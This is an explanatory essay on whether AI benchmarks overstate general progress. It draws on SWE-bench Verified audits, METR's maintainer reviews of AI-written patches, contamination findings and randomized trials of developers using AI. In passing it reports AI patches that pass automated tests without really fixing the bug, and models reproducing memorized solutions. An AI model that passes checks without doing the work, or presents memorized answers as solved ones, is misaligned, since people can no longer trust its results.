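# Whether AI benchmarks are selected for tractability and so overstate general progress

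## What the claim says and how benchmark tasks are chosen

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. GSM8K, a well-known early benchmark, consists of grade-school math word problems. A model writes a short answer to each problem, a program checks the answers against a key, and the model's score is the share that match. Benchmarks now exist for coding, graduate-level science, law and office work, and most charts of AI progress plot benchmark scores over time. When the leading models all score so high that a benchmark no longer distinguishes them, researchers call it saturated and build a harder one.

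A long-standing worry is that benchmark scores overstate AI's progress on work in general because of how the tasks are chosen. A task can enter a benchmark only if somebody can write it down, separate it from its context and grade it cheaply, and tasks of that kind may also be the easiest for AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), who work at Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks, gave a recent version of this argument in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They named three reasons why AI keeps passing humans on new benchmarks while its economic impact seems to grow more slowly: builders calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI rather than people, they often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

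### Level, trend and breadth

The claim that benchmarks overstate AI progress can refer to level, meaning how capable AI is at one date, or to trend, meaning how fast capability changes. A benchmark overstates the level if, for example, a model scores 90% on coding tasks but would finish far fewer than 90% of the coding jobs that turn up in a company. That benchmark could easily still measure the trend correctly, just as a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos heavy still shows how much weight you have lost.

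The claim can instead be about breadth. A benchmark may accurately measure how well models do its tasks and how fast they are improving, even if those tasks make up a small part of what people do all day. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a news summary of a study, reports how much of that work is touched by benchmarks for agents, which are AI models that work through many steps with tools such as a browser or code editor. The benchmark with the best coverage, OpenAI's set of office tasks called GDPval, touched 47.8% of work activities. All the benchmarks together touched 56.5% of activities, but 85.4% of the study's 41 categories of skill. How serious the gap is therefore depends on whether a skill that a model shows in one activity carries over to others.

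Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, splitting each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the key. A high score supports a claim about reasoning only if the task represents the phenomenon well and the metric accurately measures success at the task. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmarks met these conditions. Yet researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

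People who build benchmarks disagree about how much this matters. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham argued that readers expect too much of them. A model that does well on self-contained graduate science problems will, barring cheating, do well on others of the same kind, and the benchmark was never meant to measure anything else. In his view benchmarks are better than they have ever been; around 2019 it was unclear that they correlated with anything. His colleague Tom Adamczewski was less comfortable. Had someone told him in 2020 that AI would answer such questions, he would have predicted far larger economic effects than followed, and he suspects that something about long, real tasks is hard to capture in a benchmark. Burnham's defense answers the charge about level, provided readers understand what each benchmark measures, but he in effect concedes the charge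 about breadth.

### Samples of convenience

Automatic scoring is much older than today's AI models. In the 2020 workshop paper *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues trace it to speech recognition and machine translation. Researchers in those fields settled on a "common task framework", in which competitors use a public training set and a referee automatically scores every entry against hidden test data. Much of the attraction was speed, since researchers who had updated their experiments twice a year could now evaluate them every hour.

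Raji and colleagues argue that the builders of a serious benchmark of "general" ability would start from a theory of that ability. They find "samples of convenience" instead. The task in one popular early dataset is to sort iris flowers, which is of no interest to botanists. The creators of GLUE, a suite of tests for general language understanding, found its subtasks through an informal survey of colleagues. In ImageNet, the photo collection that drove a decade of work on computer vision, the objects tend to be in the middle of the picture. Computer scientists of the 1950s and 1960s took up chess partly because it had a rating system, a technical literature and many enthusiasts. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, later said the result was as if geneticists had spent their efforts on breeding racing fruit flies.

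Some of this had an innocent reason. *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*, a forum post about an essay from Epoch AI, notes that researchers who worked on language models in 2016 mostly did not imagine them doing economically useful work. They may have deliberately chosen cheap, simple proxies, which progress then overtook.

Raji and colleagues make a strong case that benchmarks cover too narrow a range of tasks to measure general ability, but they do not show that models do worse on the tasks left out. The claim that benchmarks overstate progress also assumes that tasks convenient for benchmark builders tend to be easy for models. That is not always true. Chess, for example, was a convenient task, but computers needed decades to beat the best players.

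The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organizations, makes a version of this claim. It describes an "evaluation gap" in which AI systems often perform impressively in controlled tests but less well in real conditions, and it states that automated laboratory testing often overestimates practical usefulness. The report attributes the gap to several causes, including outdated tests, narrow tasks and contamination, which is training on questions that appear in the test. Of these, only narrow tasks are a matter of selection, and removing all contamination would not make the tasks any broader.

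### How a task gets into a benchmark

Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on hard tasks done through a computer's command line. Drawing on the experience of Terminal-Bench contributors, Bercovich (2026) writes in *Good Benchmarks* that every task must be verifiable by a program, completely specified, solvable, difficult, and realistic enough that a professional would recognize it as paid work. Each task must also be graded on its outcome, not its process, and be robust, meaning that it behaves the same on any suitable machine at any time.

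In an invented example, an engineer at an online shop receives many complaints that the checkout page is slow and confusing, and she spends a week working on the page. A benchmark builder wants to turn that week's work into a task.

The builder first has to specify the task. Bercovich's rule of thumb is that two experts who read the description should write checking programs that accept the same solutions. No two experts would do that for "confusing", so the builder keeps only "slow" and asks for a page that loads within 200 milliseconds and otherwise behaves as before. The task no longer includes the two days of work in which the engineer figured out what the customers were complaining about.

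Those two days may have been the hard part. Bercovich calls it "a huge issue" that some tasks turn out to be trivial once somebody specifies them well. When a reviewer and an author disagree about whether a detail belongs in the instructions, he suggests adding it and considering the task weak if it drops from very hard to very easy, because then it was only testing a fact that the agent lacked. This is sensible advice for a benchmark, but at the shop, finding the missing fact was a good part of the job. Writing a task down completely can therefore remove some of what made it difficult, which is some support for the premise that the historical argument lacked.

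Next the builder has to isolate the task. The rules forbid reliance on live external services, and the test environment must contain everything the agent needs. The task therefore leaves out the real payment provider, the customers, and the colleague who remembers why the page works as it does. Benchmarks of economically valuable work also use isolated tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of these benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and judged the tasks well-defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not imply the automation of whole digital professions. They still expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness.

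The program that grades solutions should be almost certain to catch errors and to accept correct solutions, including ones the task's author never thought of. Bercovich tells builders to reject any task with a subjective grade, such as "make this game more fun". A program can time the shop's page, but it can't judge whether customers like it better.

Finally, benchmarks are expensive to build and run. Some Terminal-Bench tasks took months of back-and-forth and well over forty hours of work between author and reviewer. Each new model has to be tested at further expense, and human grading costs even more. Adamczewski said in the Epoch AI podcast that human grading on a thousand-item benchmark would historically have been "ludicrous". Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the kind of benchmark that resulted from these pressures: text-only, easy to grade,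 requiring at most a few hours of an expert's time, and on which experts still outperform AI. The essay declares this formula obsolete because models have caught up. Builders can still find plenty of tasks that models fail if they drop any one of these requirements, but doing so takes more time and money.

The survey by Bean and colleagues suggests how far these pressures shaped the field. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching was used in scoring 81.3% of them and was the only method for 40.7%, while 1.8% relied on human ratings alone. Selection can also affect which questions are asked within a topic. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam will have used numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score would not predict success with larger numbers.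 However, the survey covers conference papers from 2018 to 2024 and so misses much of the recent work on agents. Bercovich's essay, from July 2026, counts against the claim in one respect, because he wants real work and most of the first Terminal-Bench tasks were things that a contributor had once had to do on the job. But a task must meet all seven of his requirements, so a realistic task that no program can grade is excluded.

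### What is too awkward and what is too easy

The exclusions described so far form a tractability filter, which removes tasks that are hard to specify, isolate, grade or run cheaply. Builders also apply a difficulty filter, removing tasks that current models already solve, because a benchmark on which every model scores 100% cannot rank them.

The two filters have opposite effects on how able AI appears. If tasks that are awkward to benchmark are also harder for AI, the tractability filter raises scores above what AI would achieve on work in general. The difficulty filter lowers scores because it removes the work that AI does well. If the best model scores 10% on a new benchmark, that does not mean AI can do 10% of the work in that field. Which filter has the larger effect depends on the benchmark and its age, because models improve while the tasks stay the same.

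Choosing tasks by difficulty also shapes the trend in scores. Thomas Kwa works at METR, which measures how long and complex a task AI agents can handle. In a January 2026 note on the limits of METR's measurements, he wrote that his team, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years. If developers guess right, scores will start near the bottom and approach the top in about that time. A steep rise on a single benchmark and the flat stretch that follows therefore result partly from how its tasks were chosen, and you can't learn much from either about the speed of AI progress in general.

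### Whatever a program can grade, a developer can train on

The tractability filter matters mainly because models don't learn everything in the same way. Developers now train models extensively with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This requires tasks that a program can mark quickly, cheaply and reliably, which benchmark builders also look for. Tasks that suit benchmarks therefore tend to suit training too, and models get the most practice on the kind of work that benchmarks contain. This is the stronger reason to believe that convenient tasks are easy for AI, though it did not apply to the iris flowers.

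Kwa says that anyone who wants to build gradable tasks that do not overstate real-world performance at all would essentially have to make more realistic training tasks than the AI laboratories do, which is hard. The laboratories have far more money to spend on the problem. Keeping a benchmark secret prevents contamination, but as Burnham remarked in the Epoch AI podcast, someone at a laboratory may happen to buy a training environment that looks a lot like it.

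The more that training on checkable tasks improves models at other work, the less benchmarks overstate general progress. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports some encouraging signs. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably never trained them on. They also do nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in common ones on MirrorCode, a test in which an agent rebuilds an existing program without seeing its source code. But a program can mark the answers in both tests, so they are evidence only that skill spreads within checkable work. Whether it spreads further is an open question. Burnham, who wrote the piece, thinks it entirely possible that the gains carry over to other work with little loss, but doesn't pursue the question.

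### Merging benchmarks does not remove the selection

One natural response is to stop relying on any single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their model gives each AI model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and then assumes

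$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope says how sharply scores rise around that point. A computer then searches for the values that fit all the known scores best. Since benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the method can compare an old model with a new one even if the two never took the same test. This largely deals with saturation, and with the built-in steepness of any one benchmark's curve.

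Combining benchmarks into one scale does not remove the tractability filter. Averaging cancels errors that differ from test to test, but nearly all benchmarks share this one. If 38 benchmarks all leave out work that no one can grade cheaply, then *C* measures ability only at the work that remains, however well the curve fits. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their scale inherits the limits of its component benchmarks, which often lack realism, fall far short of the full range of economically useful tasks, and probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning. Users can give more weight to the benchmarks they trust, but this does not add tasks that are missing from all of them.

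Scores on different benchmarks, even in different fields, rise and fall together across models, which is why the index can summarize them in a single number. Burnham sees two possible explanations. A general factor of ability, a bit like IQ in humans, may underlie the scores, in which case the index might also indicate how well models do work that nobody has tested. Or companies may improve their models in every field they care about with each release, for instance by procuring training data field by field. The index would then indicate little about the fields they neglect.

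The single number also hides real differences. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put that OpenAI model at 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 167 in software engineering. Ranking at the top means only that a model beats other models. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's offices in November. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

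### Level and trend in numbers

A calculation with invented figures shows why we can learn little about the trend in AI performance from evidence about its level. Suppose that checkable tasks are 40% of all work, the benchmark is a fair sample of them, and AI succeeds at the rates below.

| Invented success rates | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable work (the benchmark score) | 40% | 90% | 95% |
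| The rest | 20% | 30% | 55% |
| All work | 28% | 54% | 71% |

Between years 1 and 2, the benchmark score rises 50 points and the true figure rises 26, so the benchmark overstates the trend. In year 2 the benchmark score is 90%, while the true figure is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 54%, so the benchmark overstates the level by 36 points. Over the following year, the benchmark score rises 5 points and the true figure rises 17, so the benchmark understates the trend.

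In general, let *c* be the checkable share of work, *B* the success rate on it and *U* the rate on the rest. The true rate is *T* = *cB* + (1 − *c*)*U*, and a line of algebra gives

$$B - T = (1-c)(B-U), \qquad \Delta B - \Delta T = (1-c)(\Delta B - \Delta U)$$

where Δ means the change over a year. The benchmark overstates the level whenever AI is better at checkable work than at the rest. It overstates the trend only when AI is also improving faster there. That may well be true in the years when developers pour training into checkable tasks, and it becomes arithmetically difficult once the score nears 100%, because the benchmark has no room left to rise.

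Whether the benchmark overstates the speed of progress also depends on how the trend is measured. From year 2 to year 3, failures fell from 10% to 5% on the benchmark and from 46% to 29% across all work. The benchmark improved by fewer percentage points, but its failure rate fell by a larger proportion (50% against 37%), so by that measure it still overstates the speed of progress.

*U* is hard to estimate in practice. Automatic graders cannot measure it, by definition, so an estimate has to come from people who judge finished work or from the results of using AI for the work in the field. Both methods are slow and expensive, and their results often describe models that developers have already replaced.

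## SWE-bench Verified: code that passes tests but would not be merged

Researchers have compared automatic graders with human judgments of finished work most directly in software development. Much of that comparison concerns SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task programming benchmark that AI companies routinely cited in their model releases from 2024 until early 2026. Its tasks come from real software projects, so the developers who run those projects can say whether they would accept a model's code.

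### How the tasks were chosen

The projects are open source, so anyone can read the code and propose changes to it. They keep their code in repositories on GitHub, where users report bugs and request features in "issues". Anyone with a solution can submit a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code (a patch) with an explanation. The project's maintainers, the developers responsible for the code, review it and often ask for revisions. If they are satisfied, they merge the change into the official code.

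Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned these records into a benchmark. They wanted tasks that existing models would fail but that were easy to verify, so they filtered for both difficulty and tractability from the start. They began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in Python. They kept a pull request only if maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue and it changed the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. They then ran the tests before and after applying the human solution, and kept only tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests.

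A model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. A program applies the patch and runs the tests for the fix, and others (a median of 51) that check whether the patch broke anything else. The model solves the task if every test passes. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

Some of these tasks were faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a 2024 review in which software engineers checked 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. They removed tasks whose tests rejected correct solutions and tasks whose descriptions were too vague. Both steps made the benchmark fairer, but removing vague tasks also made it less representative of the issues maintainers receive.

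The requirement that every task come with tests excludes a lot of work. When Jimenez and colleagues dropped it for a separate set of training examples, they could gather 19,000 issues with solutions from 37 other projects. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) automated the original process for 20 programming languages. Of about 580,000 candidates that already had a linked issue and changed tests, only 32,079 met the remaining requirements. The software had to install and run reliably, a test had to go from failing to passing, and three language models all had to judge the issue clear enough to work from. Some candidates failed only because the software was hard to install, which doesn't make a task harder for AI. But requiring a clear issue probably does remove harder tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues built their collection for reinforcement learning, so models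 now train on tasks that have passed nearly the same filters as the benchmark's.

The range is narrow in other ways too. Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplies 850 of the original 2,294 tasks (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). The human solutions change 33 lines of code on average. The tests check only how the code behaves, not whether it is readable or follows the project's conventions, though maintainers care about both when they decide whether to merge.

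### Maintainers review the patches

In a study published in March 2026, METR had four active maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks instead of relying on the benchmark's automated tests. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx and one was from pytest. Those three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

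The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they would on any pull request. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch, though some may have guessed from the style. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had instructed the agents to write proper ones. In this respect the review was more lenient than a real one. It was also artificial because the issues were old and the usual automatic checks were not running.

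Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which maintainers had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by this human baseline. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The benchmark's own scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

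The adjustment assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. Let *T* be the share of a model's patches that deserve merging, *M* the share that reviewers accept, and *f* the share of undeserving patches that they let through. If all the human patches deserved merging, then

$$M = 0.68\,T + f\,(1-T), \qquad T = \frac{M-f}{0.68-f}$$

With *M* = 34% and *f* = 0, *T* is 50%, which is METR's figure. If reviewers accepted 10% of the undeserving patches (*f* = 10%), *T* would be 41%. So if anything, assuming *f* = 0 favors the models.

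After the adjustment, benchmark scores were still 24.2 percentage points higher on average than the maintainers' merge rates. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. METR also tried a laxer standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but the models' scores were still about half their test scores, so minor objections do not fully explain the gap. The gap looks larger when measured by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model should succeed half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, although the benchmark has too few long tasks to make these estimates precise.

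Some rejected patches were merely untidy or did not follow the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or did not properly fix the problem in the issue. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its patch passed without really working. Claude 4 Opus had a merge rate only slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was notably weak in that area.

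Only the patches with untidy code are clear evidence that the benchmark was selected for tractability. If a patch passes the tests without fixing the bug, the tests were inadequate, and better ones might have caught it. Testing whether the next developer will be able to follow the code is much harder.

### Weak evidence that the gap is widening

METR also estimated how much faster the benchmark scores rose than the merge rates. The table gives its results for several ways of dividing the data, with standard errors in parentheses. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

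| Data used | Average gap (points) | Growth of the gap (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Without GPT-5, which did not set a record | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

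The gap in level appears in every row, but its growth is less consistent. In scikit-learn the gap seems to have shrunk, and without GPT-5 the estimate of its growth is mostly noise. METR calls this only weak evidence that maintainers would see slower improvement than the benchmark shows.

Even a solid result in points per year would be hard to interpret. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass the tests. If the benchmark score rises from 40% to 80%, the merge rate rises from 20% to 40%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to 40, even though both have doubled and a passing patch is as likely to be merged as before.

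The blog Entropic Thoughts drew a much stronger conclusion from METR's data, namely that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It fitted several lines to the five merge rates, leaving out one model at a time and predicting it from the others. A flat line predicted best, with an error score of 0.0100 against 0.0129 for a gentle upward slope. This seems like far too little evidence for the conclusion. With five noisy points, a flat line will often predict better than a sloping one even if there is a real trend, because it has fewer parameters to estimate. The five models were also a mixture of companies' largest models and cheaper ones. And merge rates don't measure progress from patches that don't work to patches that work but need tidying, which is where Claude 4 Opus improved most.

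### How much repair the patches need

METR had made a smaller comparison in August 2025, shortly after its randomized trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. METR's *Research Update* used 18 issues from two of the trial's projects. The issues had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the human developer's tests, and it passed all of those tests in 38% of attempts. METR staff reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests in detail and found that none was ready to merge.

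Four of the 15 pull requests had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one got the core logic wrong despite passing. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four mergeable, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. Across all 15, the average estimate was 42 minutes. These are rough guesses by people who did not write the original code, and four pull requests is a tiny sample. But if the estimates are about right, the agent's work had considerable value, even though its strict merge rate would be zero.

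METR also concluded from the study that the core logic of the real issues was no harder for AI than that of its own benchmark tasks, which are mostly graded by programs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on benchmark tasks that took a person an hour. It passed the tests on 38% of the real issues, which took somewhat longer, and METR considered the two results close. The real work was harder because of everything else a maintainer expects. With only 18 issues, however, the 38% has a margin of error of 19 points either way, so a moderate difference in difficulty is still possible.

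METR also chose only issues whose human solution came with tests, as in SWE-bench. One was a request for a function that cuts a piece out of a text while treating a compound emoji as a single character. It included the function's name, its three arguments and a link to related code. METR notes that such issues may be more clearly scoped than most. The study therefore compares two sets of tasks that are both easy to check, and does not show how the agent would do on vaguer ones.

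None of the patches in the August study were mergeable, compared with about half of the passing patches in the March study. Several differences between the studies could explain this gap. The human solutions in the August study changed over 500 lines on average, against about 17 in the March sample. The August reviewers also counted missing tests as a failure, and the August study tested only one, older model.

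### One attempt and no feedback

METR does not claim that its results reveal a fundamental limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt at each task, whereas human developers usually get comments from a maintainer and try again, and the human patches in the baseline were the final versions. Telling the agent that it had forgotten the documentation might have fixed one of the most common faults in the August study in a minute. Better initial instructions, such as a description of the project's standards, might also have helped. These points matter if the question is how useful AI can be to a developer who supervises it, but they don't show that a model with a benchmark score of 60% could resolve 60% of issues by itself.

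The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The newest model METR's maintainers reviewed, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from autumn 2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar blinded review of 2026 models.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that METR's finding helped inspire. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and specified what would make them reject a solution. Lu, Pan and colleagues work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin and so has an interest in how people measure such agents. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Tests check the solution's behavior, other programs check that it changes no more than necessary, and a language model judges its style. The agent receives the project's guidelines on testing and style, so its instructions are better than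 those in METR's studies.

Clear guidelines had evidently not solved the problem by June 2026, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100. One task was to write a single function for printing all of a program's warnings. When a warning ran to several lines, Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program's output was correct, so the code would have passed a test of its behavior. It failed the maintainer's criteria because it could go wrong if somebody later changed where warnings are sent.

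Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria than the previous version. Some criteria cover work the instructions don't mention, such as fixing the same bug elsewhere in the code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. Because the tasks were filtered by difficulty, none of these figures estimates the share of everyday pull requests that a maintainer would accept.

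FrontierCode shows that some of what tests miss can be graded automatically, though this takes more than 40 hours of a maintainer's time per task. Developers can also train on such criteria, so models may improve quickly at the things METR's maintainers complained about.

### Merges in real projects

Agents now submit many pull requests to real projects, which provides evidence on newer tools. In its review of earlier research, *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that maintainers accept agents' pull requests less often than human ones in the same popular repositories. Maintainers also accepted pull requests made with the coding agent Claude Code less often than others by the same developers in the same projects. This fits METR's finding, but rejections have many causes, including duplicate submissions and reviewers who never finish. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*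 (2026), based on a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests, concluded that merge outcomes reflect both the agent's ability and the project's habits.

A merge doesn't guarantee that the code is good, either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 agent pull requests after they were merged and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same repositories. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make software run faster. Nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. Maintainers evidently let some bad patches through, so *f* in the formula above is unlikely to be zero, and a merge rate can also overstate AI's ability.

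### Contamination and faulty tests

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, for reasons largely separate from maintainers' standards. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know why models still failed the remaining tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

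Flaws of this kind lower scores. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could honestly solve them, scores would stall at around 84%, and a small rise just below that ceiling would be weak evidence of how fast models were improving.

Contamination raises scores. The tasks and their solutions are public, and many developers train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the issue did not call for, and the model's written reasoning referred to a later version of Django that has it. Faulty tests can therefore increase the effect of contamination. If a test requires a name that the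 issue doesn't give, a model may fix the problem and still fail unless it has memorized the solution.

Neither fault explains much of the gap that METR found. A model that has memorized the human fix will write code similar to what maintainers once merged, so contamination should raise its merge rate along with its benchmark score. Overly strict tests could matter more, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. When METR showed maintainers 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, it found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution on only one issue. That sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that the problem is worse among the hardest tasks. But overly strict tests cannot explain why maintainers rejected patches that passed them.

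Comparisons between benchmarks are less informative. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite OpenAI's audit to support their view that human-level general AI is mathematically impossible. They note that leading models scored about 23% on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, when it came out, while comparable models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They concede that the newer tasks are also longer and harder, so the drop does not show how much of the older score was due to contamination.

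METR's maintainers judged patches only for tasks that had already passed every filter, so the 24-point gap measures what tests overlook in those tasks. It does not capture the effect of task selection, such as any extra difficulty in issues that had no tests or that reviewers discarded as too vague. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it found less contamination there. But SWE-bench Pro still uses tests to grade code, so a model can score well on it with code that a maintainer would not merge.

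## Randomized trials of software developers using AI

Reviewing patches shows whether AI can finish a job alone, but most developers work alongside it, prompting, checking and correcting. They need to know about uplift, the change in a person's speed or output caused by access to AI. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can mislead, because the users may be faster programmers anyway, or may save AI for the work that suits it. A randomized trial assigns access to AI at random, by person or by task, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the AI.

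### Early trials found large gains

The first versions of GitHub Copilot suggested code as a programmer typed. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers a web browser's requests, as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot took 55.8% less time than those without.

Writing the server was much like a benchmark task, except that programmers worked with the model. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that the server was very basic, that the programmers could see the automatic tests it had to pass, and that the model had probably trained on a lot of similar code. They also cite a Google trial that found a 21% speedup, again on an artificial task.

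*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company that found an average gain of 26%. Junior developers accounted for most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their code well sped up little or not at all. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) says the trial measured completed tasks, and cites a separate analysis in which weekly pull requests rose by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

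These developers were doing their ordinary jobs, so nobody had picked the tasks for being easy to grade. The weak point is the outcome measure, because a count of output can rise even if the company gets no more useful software. A developer can split one change into two pull requests, and AI can make code longer without making it do more.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

In the trial that Becker and colleagues ran for METR, developers chose their tasks before anyone knew whether they could use AI on them. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers listed bugs they wanted to fix and features they wanted to add in their own open-source projects. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one.

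One task was to fix a program that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it counted each extra exclamation mark as another sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. After the coin flip, the developer had to work without AI and finished in 24 minutes.

When the rules allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Their code then went through the project's normal review, and they reported how much time they had spent before and after the review. METR paid them $150 an hour and had them record their screens.

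The developers knew their code very well. They had worked on their projects for five years on average and had each made about 1,500 contributions. On average, the projects were ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. Most had strict standards.

The trial measured the change in time per task,

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

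so a positive value means that tasks took longer with AI. Over 246 tasks, *S* came out at +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the coin flips had by chance sent slightly harder tasks to the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this, which brought the figure down.

The interval only just excludes zero, and there is a lot of variation around the average. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated an average effect of 10–20% and a 66–79% probability of a slowdown. It concluded that the data were compatible with large speedups as well as large slowdowns. This is a good reason not to assume that +19% applies to every developer, even among people like those in the trial.

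| Trial | Work | Measure | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | One small program, written from scratch | Time | 56% less |
| Google | An artificial coding task | Time | 21% less |
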